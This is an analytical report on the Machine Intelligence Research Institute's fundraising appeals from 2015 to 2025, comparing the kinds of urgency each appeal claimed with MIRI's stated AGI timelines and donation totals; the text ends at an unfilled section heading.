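# MIRI's fundraising appeals and its statements on when AGI will arrive, 2015 to 2026

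## MIRI, its fundraisers and the kinds of urgency an appeal can claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose at first was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It later became a small research group in mathematics and computer science that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Technical research was its main focus until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). Since then it has tried to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every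 cognitive task.

MIRI ran seven formal fundraisers between July 2015 and December 2025, and it often told donors that money given now would do more good than money given later. It gave different reasons in different years, and some of them would apply equally if powerful AI were half a century away. The advice was therefore not always a forecast that powerful AI was close, though it may sometimes have been one.

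### How MIRI pays its bills

Two public fundraisers brought in $960,000 of MIRI's roughly $1.6 million in revenue in 2015, with another $467,000 from other gifts and $167,000 from grants (MIRI, 2016). Large funders then became a bigger source of money than the fundraisers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave $500,000 in 2016 and recommended $3.75 million over three years in 2017. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) reported a total of $5,849,500 from 745 contributors, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. A year later, MIRI had taken in about $4.3 million before its fundraiser opened. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together nearly four times what the December 2025 fundraiser had raised.

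The appeals are therefore a poor guide to MIRI's finances after 2016. Their wording is still useful evidence, because it shows how MIRI explained to strangers why it wanted their money and why it wanted it that month.

### Who speaks for MIRI

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is its best-known writer. Nate Soares became executive director at the start of June 2015, according to his Effective Altruism Forum post *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, and wrote that year's appeals in the first person. Malo Bourgon became chief operating officer in 2016 and chief executive in 2023, when Soares became president. Rob Bensinger answered donors' questions during the summer 2015 fundraiser and became research communications manager in March 2016. Colm Ó Riain, as head of growth, wrote MIRI's review of its 2018 fundraiser.

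These people don't always speak for the institute, and MIRI has been fairly open about that. MIRI (2019) described a flat structure in its December appeal, with researchers forming their own models of the alignment problem, and warned that one researcher's direction doesn't necessarily represent anyone else's. An employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum labelled a comment as closer to the "opinion of an employee" than to MIRI's position, and added that they could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon.

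So a date that Yudkowsky gives in an interview is his own, not MIRI's. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is a borderline case. MIRI (2017) told donors that its picture of the strategic landscape had changed and sent them to the essay for "our new views", so it seems fair to treat the essay as a statement of MIRI's views as well as his.

### The seven fundraisers

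| Fundraiser | Dates | Targets | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Six weeks from 17 July | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5M; $3M; $6M | $631,957 | 263 |
| Winter 2015 | 1–31 December | $150,000; $450,000; $1M; $6M | $351,298 | 175 |
| 2016 | 16 September – 31 October | $750,000; $1M; $1.25M | $589,248 | 251 |
| 2017 | 1–31 December | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 |
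| 2018 | 26 November – 31 December | $500,000; $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | December, closing on the 31st | $1M | $601,120 | Over 259 |
| 2025 | 1–31 December | $6M | $3,402,437, of which $1.6M was a matching grant | About 350 |

The December 2019 drive was the last formal fundraiser before 2025. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says that gifts in 2020 and 2021 made further drives unnecessary.

MIRI's own figures differ slightly between sources, but not enough to change the order of the totals. The winter 2015 row follows MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), while a MIRI newsletter reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters, and Other MIRI News* (2016) gives $351,411 from 176 people. For 2016, MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) gives $589,316 from 247 donors; the row above uses the count MIRI published that December, by which time late gifts had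 also closed the gap to $750,000. The 2017 figures come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), but MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341 donors, a larger discrepancy that MIRI did not explain.

The fundraising totals are a poor measure of how persuasive each year's argument was. In 2017 cryptocurrency made up 66% of the money, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2018, after prices had fallen, MIRI put the share from cryptocurrency holders at about 6%. The total fell sharply between the two drives, but without the cryptocurrency money they raised roughly $850,000 and $895,000. MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is right if the matching grant counts. Donors themselves gave about $1.8 million, less than in 2017 even after subtracting the $300,000 match that three poker players provided in 2017.

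MIRI based its fundraising targets on its budgets. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019 and had so far raised about $4.3 million in 2018, so it set its first target at the $500,000 difference (MIRI, 2018). The 2019 target of $1 million would leave MIRI with enough reserves to cover 1.25 to 1.5 years of spending. By 2025 it was aiming for two years. None of these calculations includes a date for powerful AI. Such a date could still have influenced them, since an institute that expected to run out of time might hire faster, but readers have to look for it in the text around the numbers.

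### AGI, timelines and medians

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. MIRI's 2015 appeals mostly use the term "smarter-than-human AI", which could cover anything from AGI to superintelligence. The difference matters in predicting dates, because a person can expect AGI in one decade and superintelligence in the next.

A timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and the clearest way to state one is as a probability for each date. The median is the date before which a person puts half of their probability. Imagine two people in 2015:

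| AGI arrives by | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2065 | 80% | 60% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2040, but the second gives three times the probability to AGI within ten years, and twice the probability to AGI taking more than fifty years or never coming. Someone deciding whether to give this year or in 2025 would care a good deal about the top row, which can't be inferred from the median.

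Much of what organisations write about the future is vague. MIRI (2015) wrote in its winter appeal that smarter-than-human AI "may be 50 years or more away". People with very different forecasts could agree with that sentence, including someone whose median estimate is 2100. It rules out confidence that AGI is near, but little else.

### Four reasons to give now

In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, MIRI recalled that it had leaned towards "now > later" when supporters had asked whether to give now or wait. This advice doesn't include a reason, and neither do phrases that merely sound urgent. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) described the time as "a critical moment in the field of AI", which a hurried reader could take to mean that AGI was close, though the phrase is about a field of research. At least four different beliefs could justify the advice to give now. A quick way to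 separate them is to ask how the case for giving now would change if the donor learned that AGI was thirty years further off than they had thought.

**Field-shaping urgency** is the claim that a young research field is easier to influence now than it will be later. The model case is MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, from July 2015, in which Soares argued that other funders would probably arrive within five years and that researchers had not yet settled how to approach long-term safety. Neither point depends on a belief about when AGI will arrive. The argument would still hold if AGI took thirty years longer to arrive, but very short timelines would weaken it, since a field with only five years left has little time to use a good start.

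**Lead-time urgency** means giving now because the work takes so long that it must start well before AGI is near. A donor's expected date for AGI matters only relative to the length of the work. If the research takes 40 years, a person who expects AGI in 50 has ten years of slack, and a person who expects it in 30 is already late. The winter 2015 appeal comes closest to this kind of urgency, since MIRI wanted to begin today even though AGI might be half a century off. Three of MIRI's reasons were grounds for thinking the problem hard and dangerous. These were the high ceiling on machine capability, the trouble of specifying goals for a system that pursues them in unexpected ways, and the incentives such a system would have to work against its operators. The remaining reason, that AI progress may speed up as systems become good at software engineering, does bear on timing. But the appeal contains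 no estimate of how long the research would take, so readers have to infer from the problem's difficulty that the work would be slow.

**Short-timeline urgency** is the argument that donors should give now because AGI is likely to arrive soon. Most people assume this is the argument they are hearing. It depends on a belief about the date, and it would fail if AGI were thirty years further away. It also requires a reasonably high probability of early arrival, so a median estimate alone doesn't show whether someone holds this view. The 2017 appeal shows how hard this kind of urgency can be to identify. In it, MIRI argued that the world would have to respond under time pressure if there were a serious risk of AGI leading to existential catastrophe within a few decades. That claim is conditional, and a few decades is a long time for a donor deciding whether to give this December or next.

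**Political-window urgency** rests on the belief that governments and the public may be open to action only for the next few years. This belief doesn't have to depend on when AGI arrives. A donor could think that legislators will lose interest by 2029 whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2060. But a donor could also think that the window closes because AGI arrives, after which it is too late to legislate, and in that case the urgency does depend on a short timeline. This may be true of MIRI's 2025 appeal, which asked for money to "improve the conversation about superintelligence", so its reasons for haste need close reading.

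An appeal can combine several of these kinds of urgency. It can also deliberately avoid the question of dates. In 2016, for example, MIRI told donors that future developments in AI were highly uncertain and that it therefore concentrated on work likely to be useful in many scenarios.

### Closing dates and matching money

Every fundraiser also has an end date, and sometimes another funder will match gifts up to a limit. Both give donors a reason to act soon that is unrelated to AI, as they would in a museum's appeal for a roof.

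Deadlines had a large effect on when MIRI's donors gave. In December 2025 they gave $514,853 before the 25th and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on the 31st. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had offered to match the first $1.6 million. During the drive, Mueller projected in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* that MIRI would raise $368,000 by the closing date if the pace held, and he worried that it would lose more than a million dollars of the match. The final total was almost five times his projection, because donors waited for the deadline. They had done the same in 2016, when the last week nearly doubled the total. In 2019 MIRI raised a fifth of its total in one minute, during a Facebook matching event that donors got up early for. The event's $7 million matching pool ran out within 14 seconds.

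In 2025 MIRI wrote that its drive "ends at midnight on Dec 31". This was a deadline for donations and was unrelated to AGI. A match can make it sensible to give before such a deadline, whatever the donor believes about AGI, because the same dollar buys more.

### Appeals, forecasts and bets

MIRI's fundraising appeals are one of four kinds of evidence about what it believed about urgency, and each kind is more reliable for some purposes than for others. The appeals are dated and public, and the institute stood behind them. But MIRI also had the most to gain from sounding urgent in them, so an appeal that concedes AGI may be 50 years away is stronger evidence of what it believed than one that hints AGI is near.

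Where MIRI itself has stated timelines, they are better evidence of a shared view, but readers need to check whose probability they give. In its winter 2015 appeal, MIRI reported that most leading AI researchers expected the best algorithms to begin strongly outperforming humans at most cognitive tasks this century. It gave no probability of its own alongside that claim.

A timeline from one person, usually Yudkowsky or Soares, tends to be more definite, but it doesn't commit anyone else to that view. That person can also change it within months without telling donors.

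Bets have the advantage that the bettor loses something by being wrong. But a bet settles only the claim in its terms. A bet that an AI system will pass a particular mathematics test by a particular year is evidence about that test. Inferring a date for AGI from it requires further assumptions, which the bettor may not share.

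## Urgency as a chance to shape a young field: the appeals of 2015 and 2016

MIRI saw signs in 2014 that interest in AI safety was rising, so it planned a larger research team, according to its *2015 in review* (2016). Interest kept growing after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. MIRI concluded that it could afford to speed up but couldn't tell by how much, so it drew up plans for several levels of funding and left the choice to depend on how much its summer 2015 fundraiser raised.

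The field was tiny at the time. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for grants to researchers, about five times the two annual budgets combined.

### The argument of *Why Now Matters*

Donors often asked Soares whether a gift now did more good than a gift later. He answered with "an emphatic yes" in *Why Now Matters*, which MIRI published on 20 July 2015, three days into the summer drive. His argument has five premises:

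1. There is a decent chance that very large funders will enter AI alignment within five years.
2. MIRI could usefully grow faster than its present funding allows.
3. AI researchers are starting to take long-term safety seriously but have little consensus on how to study it, so people working on it now can influence the field's direction.
4. MIRI has thought about these problems for a long time and is well placed to have that influence.
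5. If MIRI begins to scale up in 2018 instead of 2015, it may already have missed big opportunities.

The date of AGI isn't among these premises. To support the premise about funders, Soares pointed out that the National Science Foundation might start to fund safety research and that Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had received money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. He cautioned that the money might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. But if he had to bet, he would bet that funding would be much easier to find five years later.

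A donor could accept that premise and reject the rest. If other people will soon pay for alignment research, a gift in 2020 replaces money that someone else would have given, which is a reason to give early to any group in the field. The case for MIRI in particular depends on its early growth changing what the field does later. Soares worried that the attention Musk and Bostrom had attracted would all go into short-term projects, such as making drones and driverless cars safer. He did not name a specific opportunity that would be gone by 2018, so the fifth premise has the least support.

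One reader objected to the premise about growth, writing that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, and was calling the lack of money to grow even faster a need. MIRI replied that Soares had not used the word "need" but that the summary was otherwise right. It could already pay for five researchers while keeping a year of spending in reserve, and further gifts would let it aim for ten. Another reader thought MIRI had simply failed to explain that speed mattered because it wanted to influence the new field before others did. That seems the best answer to the objection, but it depends heavily on the fifth premise, because paying for faster growth only makes sense if a few years' head start is worth having.

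A third reader had just given $100 and was considering a larger gift, but felt unable to judge the quality of MIRI's research. They would be more confident once mainstream AI researchers were involved, though by then a donation would do less. Their uncertainty about the research is a real reason to wait, and Soares's post doesn't address it.

### What the preference for $10 million now implies

Soares said he "would very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years." Money must grow about 14.9% a year to double in five years, so his yearly discount rate was presumably at least that high. By that standard, a donor who planned to invest the money and give it later would have needed to earn more than 14.9% a year to do better by waiting. At 7%, $10 million grows to about $14 million in five years.

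This calculation assumes that $20 million would do twice as much good as $10 million, which is doubtful for an organisation of MIRI's size. MIRI (2016) later told donors that its 2015 budget was $1.65 million, so $10 million would have covered six years at that rate. If MIRI could have done only one and a half times as much with the larger sum, the same preference implies a discount of at least 8.4% a year. A choice between two very large gifts also doesn't give an exact rate for someone deciding what to do with $500.

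A belief that AGI was close could produce the same discount. If money in 2020 would be as useful as money in 2015 unless AGI had already arrived, and useless if it had, then Soares's preference would require at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2020. MIRI published no estimate close to that. In the September 2016 version of its FAQ, MIRI reported that most of its researchers roughly accepted a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2023. Even if the whole 10% fell before 2020, other causes would have to account for a discount of about 12.5% a year.

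AGI could also make later money less valuable even if it arrived after 2020, since research begun in 2020 might come too late for AGI in 2025. Soares may have had this in mind, but in the post he explained his preference only by the arrival of funders and the value of early growth.

### "Time is of the essence"

Soares used the summer's most urgent language in the version of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. He warned that the new momentum might dissipate over the next few years or go entirely into short-term projects. "Time is of the essence", he continued, "if we want to build on these early discussions". By momentum he meant an open letter on AI safety, the first workshops on the subject at the main AI conferences, public warnings from Bill Gates and others, and a grants programme to which Open Philanthropy had added $1.2 million. He thought the issue had been nearly invisible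 in most conversations about AI a year or two earlier.

The only timeline Soares gave was that most top researchers expected software to rival and surpass human intelligence sometime this century. He added that superintelligence might follow human-level AI so quickly that there would be too little time to prepare once it looked imminent. This argument for urgency rests on the lead time needed to prepare, so it applies whether human-level AI is ten years away or eighty. In the appeal on its own website, MIRI (2015) told donors that it was well positioned to shape the field "as it enters a new phase in its development", and did not use the phrase "time is of the essence".

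The fear that interest would fade is in tension with *Why Now Matters*, in which Soares expected more money to arrive. He advised giving now in either case, because other funders would make later gifts less important if interest grew, and early gifts might prevent a decline if it didn't. Both arguments are reasonable, but Soares didn't say how strong each one was, which a donor would want to know.

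### AI that may be fifty years away

In the winter appeal, MIRI conceded that AI might be half a century off. Soares still ended the appeal by returning to *Why Now Matters* and asking for money on the same grounds as in July, the chance to help set the agenda for a young field.

The FAQ shows how this sentence fitted MIRI's own expectations. It drew on a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom of the hundred most-cited living AI researchers, 29 of whom replied. The survey asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to AGI as defined here. These are the figures MIRI gave:

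| Probability that such a machine exists | Surveyed researchers (median answer) | Most researchers at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | By 2023 | Approximately agreed |
| 50% | By 2048 | Approximately agreed |
| 90% | By 2080 | Thought it could take significantly longer |

A median of 2048 was 33 years away when MIRI wrote the winter appeal. Fifty years or more meant 2065 or later, which a typical MIRI researcher would have thought less than 50% likely. The sentence was therefore true but one-sided. MIRI could have used the same figures to write that there was a 10% chance of human-level AI within about eight years, as a fundraiser who wanted to frighten people surely would have.

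The other supporting posts are vaguer about timing. *Four Background Claims* (2015) says that MIRI's researchers "tend to lack strong beliefs" about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, though they think human-equivalent AI is likely within a century, barring catastrophe. It adds that superintelligence might come in the next few decades and would almost surely come within a century or two. The four claims, none of which includes a date, are that general intelligence exists, that AI could greatly exceed the human level, that such systems would shape the future, and that they wouldn't be beneficial by default.

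### Why MIRI didn't want to wait for signs of AGI

These claims might justify safety research without justifying it in 2015. MIRI raised this problem in *When AI Accelerates AI*, a post of 3 August, and admitted that the earlier researchers start, the more they risk working on the wrong things. Its main reply was that AI progress will probably speed up around the time that systems match humans at science and technology. It gave four reasons to expect this:

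- Systems that automate science and engineering can also automate some AI research.
- If AGI is very hard to build, people may first invent other technologies that speed up the work.
- Progress may come in jumps, especially if cheap computing power accumulates while researchers wait for an insight.
- As AI improves, more people will invest in it, and they may race each other.

If capabilities then speed up more than safety research does, those who waited have less time than they thought, and only a short period between seeing the improved algorithms and needing a finished safety method. Suppose safety research takes 20 years and AGI looks 40 years away, so researchers wait 20 years to start, expecting to finish just in time. If a breakthrough in the twentieth year leaves only ten years until AGI, the research will finish ten years late.

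MIRI distinguished expecting a speedup from claiming that AGI was near, which it said people often conflate. Some of its reasons for expecting a speedup, it noted, could equally mean that AGI was further off than many researchers thought. Advanced AI might keep looking about equally far away until shortly before someone built it, so MIRI thought it unwise to wait until AI looked close.

This is a good argument for starting some research early, but a weaker one for any particular budget, because it would have applied just as well in 2005 and a donor can't use it to judge whether MIRI should have five researchers or ten.

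The FAQ comes closer to justifying a larger team. In it, MIRI suggested that alignment might need a great many hours of research and might be harder to divide among people than capabilities work. If so, a rich funder in 2035 couldn't make up for lost decades by hiring a thousand researchers at once. MIRI also argued that useful work could be done even if AI was 50 or 100 years away, since the field lacked basic theory and theorists such as Claude Shannon and Alan Turing had made progress before practical systems existed. Like the winter appeal, the FAQ gives no estimate of how long the work would take.

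### The plan of 2016

MIRI's appeal of September 2016 contains a plan for the whole field, divided into four periods:

- **Short term:** a research community forms, agrees on what the problems are and develops formal tools for them.
- **Medium term:** researchers get a clearer picture of what smarter-than-human AI will look like and cooperate to discourage races.
- **Long term:** people use limited AI systems, aligned just well enough, to prevent accidents and misuse.
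- **Very long term:** researchers solve the full alignment problem for highly capable, autonomous systems.

The plan gives no dates. MIRI called it a vague sketch of its more optimistic scenarios and warned that "short term" and "long term" were relative. It also wrote that different timeline forecasts could have very different implications for policy, but it didn't choose a forecast. Writing to effective altruists that autumn, Soares said that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. In 2016 MIRI still said it was uncertain about timelines, and it revised its view in 2017.

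MIRI's plans for its own growth were modest. It wanted 13 to 17 technical staff and a budget of $3–4 million, and it would probably stop growing once it had reached that size with two years of reserves. It also candidly told donors that gifts beyond $1.25 million wouldn't affect its 2017 plans much, which limited the case for giving immediately.

By then other people were shaping the field too. The appeal lists *Concrete problems in AI safety*, in which researchers led by Chris Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI set out their own research directions. MIRI had also begun a new agenda on advanced machine learning systems and planned to spend about half its time on it. It didn't attribute the new agenda to outside influence.

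### If AGI is fifty years off

A donor in 2015 who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2065 could still accept Soares's premises about funders and MIRI's shortage of money, but the benefit of shaping the field would be less certain. MIRI's influence on the research agenda of 2018 would have to last 47 years, compared with 12 if AGI arrives in 2030, and several generations of researchers may throw out the early agenda for good reasons in that time. Some early choices do last that long, and a field that ignored long-term risk from the start might take decades to recover. But Soares would have needed to argue that MIRI's influence would last, and he mostly assumed it.

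If AGI is distant, donors also have more reason to wait for information. MIRI had acknowledged that early work might be misdirected, and a donor who expected AGI in fifty years could wait to see which approaches succeeded. MIRI's argument for urgency is strongest if AGI is perhaps 15 to 40 years away, a range to which its researchers assigned a large share of their probability.

### Whether the funders arrived

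Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI 14 months after *Why Now Matters*. It awarded $500,000 despite "strong reservations about MIRI's research", as Open Philanthropy put it. MIRI (2016) announced that the money would help it continue the growth it had outlined in its 2015 fundraisers and double the research team again. A small grant for retraining programmers followed, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), along with three much larger ones for general support:

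| Award | Amount | Term or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 (announced) | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for people moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| April 2020 (announced) | $7,703,750 | Two years |

The grants total about $14.8 million, and all were awarded within five years of Soares's post. The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). A committee set the size of both that grant and the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, so the number of large donors had also grown.

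Soares was right that money would become easier to find, at least for MIRI. The forecast was fairly safe, since Open Philanthropy was already making safety grants in 2015, and Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as executive director, had left in June for a research job there. Soares had named government agencies as the likely new funders, but MIRI's largest grants came from a private one.

Soares also seems to have been right that a dollar would fund a smaller share of MIRI's work later. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI (2020) estimated was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times the 2015 budget. A $1,000 gift therefore covered about 0.06% of MIRI's work in 2015 and about 0.014% in 2020. Share of a budget is a crude measure of good done, but by that measure a dollar given in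 2015 was worth over four times as much as one given in 2020, and Soares's preference required it to be worth only twice as much.

The evidence that MIRI steered the field is weaker. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach compared with other research directions. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why it then increased its support. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The views of most of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a real chance that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable.

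Early donations may have helped to produce that result. MIRI credited its 2015 fundraisers, workshops and fellows programme with several new hires. Scott Garrabrant, whose research led to logical induction, joined the staff that December. He was already a research associate, so MIRI might have hired him without the donations. If the donations did lead to his hiring, they brought in much more money than the donors gave.

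Like the reader who gave $100 in 2015, Open Philanthropy had been unsure of MIRI's research. It gave a limited sum at first, and agreed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget only after a respected outsider had vouched for the work.

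## Urgency from shorter timelines: the appeals of 2017 to 2019

By April 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought shorter AGI timelines were more likely than they had before. MIRI announced the change in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), a post about its plans for research, outreach and hiring. The post gives a rough probability tied to a specific year, 2035. None of the three fundraising appeals that followed gives a year or a probability.

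### The estimate of April 2017

MIRI gave four pieces of recent evidence for the change and said that the list was far from exhaustive:

- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it.
- AGI was getting more attention from scholars, and it was the stated goal of leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory FAIR.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing much clearer signs of profitability.
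- Successes such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, suggested that beating the best humans in such domains was easier than people might have expected.

The first three are reasons to expect more effort. Only AlphaGo bears on how hard AGI is to build. MIRI didn't regard the program as a large conceptual advance, but it was impressed that existing, fairly general methods, given plenty of computing power, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. That lowered MIRI's estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival humans elsewhere. The inference is fairly weak, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work has neither.

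On average, MIRI's researchers gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier. They had no consensus on timelines, however, and their aggregated estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not being developed by 2035.

### What "medium-to-high probability" allows

The phrase describes the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2035, so the chance that matters for urgency is the remainder. If "medium-to-high" means 50% to 80%, the remainder is between 20% and 50%. The last column below spreads that chance evenly over the 18 years from 2017.

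| No AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2035 | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 65% | 35% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8% |

Someone could have accepted MIRI's sentence whether they put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% or at 20%.

MIRI's earlier figures narrow the range a little. Most of its researchers had roughly accepted a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2048, and a straight line between those points gives about 29% by 2035. A moderately higher figure would be between the low thirties and the mid-forties, so 20% is probably too low. This estimate is rough because the earlier figures used the 2013 survey's definition of human-level AI, and MIRI didn't define AGI in the April post.

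MIRI published the aggregate without explaining how it had combined the individual estimates. It didn't include those estimates with the aggregate, in its 2018 strategy update, or in the appeals of 2017 to 2019. An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Ten researchers who all say 35% produce the same average as five who say 5% and five who say 65%. In the second case, a donor would want to know which five were setting the institute's strategy.

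For a donor choosing between giving in December 2017 and December 2018, these figures put the chance of AGI arriving between the two dates at no more than about 4%, much less than the 14.9% yearly discount implied by Soares's preference in 2015. Shorter timelines matter to such a donor mainly because research takes time. In the April post, MIRI suggested that alignment might need "a major multi-year investment of research effort in the near future", and that such an investment might not be far from sufficient. This is closer to an estimate of the length of the work than anything in the 2015 appeals, but "multi-year" could mean three years or fifteen. If it means fifteen and AGI arrives in 2035, a programme begun in 2017 would finish three years before AGI, and one begun in 2021 would finish a year after it.

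MIRI drew two conclusions from the new estimate. It would favour research that could produce results sooner and that suited AGI resembling the machine-learning systems of the day. It would also give more weight to its relationships with the groups already working on AGI and its safety, since fewer important newcomers would have time to arrive. MIRI applied this second conclusion to its dealings with DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, but left it out of the appeal it published that December. It could easily have used the same reasoning to ask for donations, because a dollar given to an existing safety group is worth more if few others will appear. In 2015 Soares had argued for early gifts on the opposite expectation, that large new funders would soon arrive.

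### Statements about time in the three appeals

| Appeal | When AGI or its dangers might come | Pace of MIRI's own work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | "over the next few decades", in a conditional sentence | The team could "grow big, and grow fast" |
| 2018 | None | "go faster"; "(quickly!)" |
| 2019 | "down the road" | "rapidly improve our understanding"; "slower than expected"; "reasonably soon"; "before too long"; "over the next few years" |

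Of the three appeals, only the 2017 one gives a timeframe for the risk. That timeframe is too vague to convey MIRI's new estimate, because a few decades from 2017 could mean the late 2030s or the 2050s.

### The December 2017 appeal

Near the top of the appeal, MIRI told donors that its new view of the strategic landscape had led it to start exploring new research directions. It wanted to hire about ten researchers and engineers over two years, and it expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It now expected to grow past the size at which it had planned to stop. Donors who read only the appeal would learn that the new view had led to a bigger budget, among other changes, but not that it included a shorter timeline.

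Donors could find out which way MIRI's estimate had moved by following the appeal's link to the April post. The appeal's other link for MIRI's "new views" led to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which doesn't include that information. In it, Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI will make it generally acceptable to say that AGI is near, so people shouldn't wait for one. This is an argument for preparing early whatever the timeline.

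The phrase about decades comes much further down, in an outline of how the world might reach a good long-term future. Reasoning backwards from that outcome, MIRI argued that people would first need a stable period to work out what they wanted, and before that would need to end the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do that was with a limited AGI, built by a careful project that was ahead of its rivals and thoroughly understood its own system. Researchers would therefore have to steer early towards designs they could understand. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". This urgency comes from the lead time the work needs, so it would apply whether AGI arrived in 2030 or in 2060.

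MIRI also weakened its own case for immediate gifts. Because its reserves were now larger, it suggested that this might be a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider "other projects that have been waiting in the wings". It added that it knew of no better use for an extra dollar than MIRI, and that the drive's results would affect its growth. The suggestion is compatible with a short timeline, since donors who expect AGI soon may still do more good by funding a group with less money, but an institute trying to frighten people into giving would be unlikely to make it.

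On the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI (2017) repeated the appeal with the same sentence about decades and the same two links. A newsletter from MIRI (2017) summarised the appeal as news, hiring goals and a larger picture of how events might go well, and did not mention timelines. Anyone could read MIRI's estimate on its website, and most donors would have easily understood it as an argument for haste, but MIRI asked for money mainly on the basis of a hiring plan.

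### "Haste is essential": the update of November 2018

MIRI wrote even less about time in its 2018 appeal. The only two phrases about speed come from a recruitment notice that MIRI quoted. The notice was aimed at anyone who could make MIRI's work of becoming less confused about alignment "go faster", and at people who took that problem seriously "(quickly!)". Neither is about when AGI will arrive. The only deadlines, in the version that MIRI (2018) posted for effective altruists, were 29 December for a matching offer from four professional poker players and 31 December for the drive.

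The recruitment notice came from *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), a much longer document that MIRI had published four days before the drive opened. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the document and the drive together, so it seems fair to count the document as part of that year's case to donors. In it, Soares wrote that MIRI's view "implies that haste is essential". His reasons were that MIRI saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophes and that many of its staff were "somewhat alarmed" by the recent pace of progress in machine learning, although they were "quite uncertain" about when humanity's deadline would come.

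This is the closest MIRI came to short-timeline urgency in the three drives, though Soares was writing mainly for engineers who might join the staff. He wrote that many people at MIRI thought short timelines "at least plausible", but that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI". He also expected the conditions for the research to stay unusually good for at least several more years, so he was evidently not planning for AGI in 2020.

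The update also makes a second argument for haste, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Soares believed that the central task was to describe the alignment problem precisely, and that this work was probably serial, with some insights having to wait until earlier ones had matured. If so, money given later couldn't replace early work, as MIRI had argued in its FAQ. But he also reported that good engineers could now help MIRI make research progress, whereas before it had known only how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. The more engineers can contribute, the more a later funder could make up for lost time by hiring them. Both claims can be true if only part of the work is serial, but Soares didn't say how much of it was.

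MIRI had meanwhile almost stopped making its 2015 argument about shaping the field. Soares wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to shift machine learning towards safety, because most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing some kind of outreach or field-building. It wanted to work directly on the core problems instead.

MIRI spent about $3.5 million in 2018, a level it had not expected to reach until 2019. It had hired only two of its ten planned researchers, so it spent much of the extra money on recruitment workshops, higher salaries and a larger internship programme. MIRI attributed the faster spending to unexpectedly generous donors. Shorter timelines might have led to the same spending, but MIRI didn't give them as the reason.

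### Research that MIRI kept private by default

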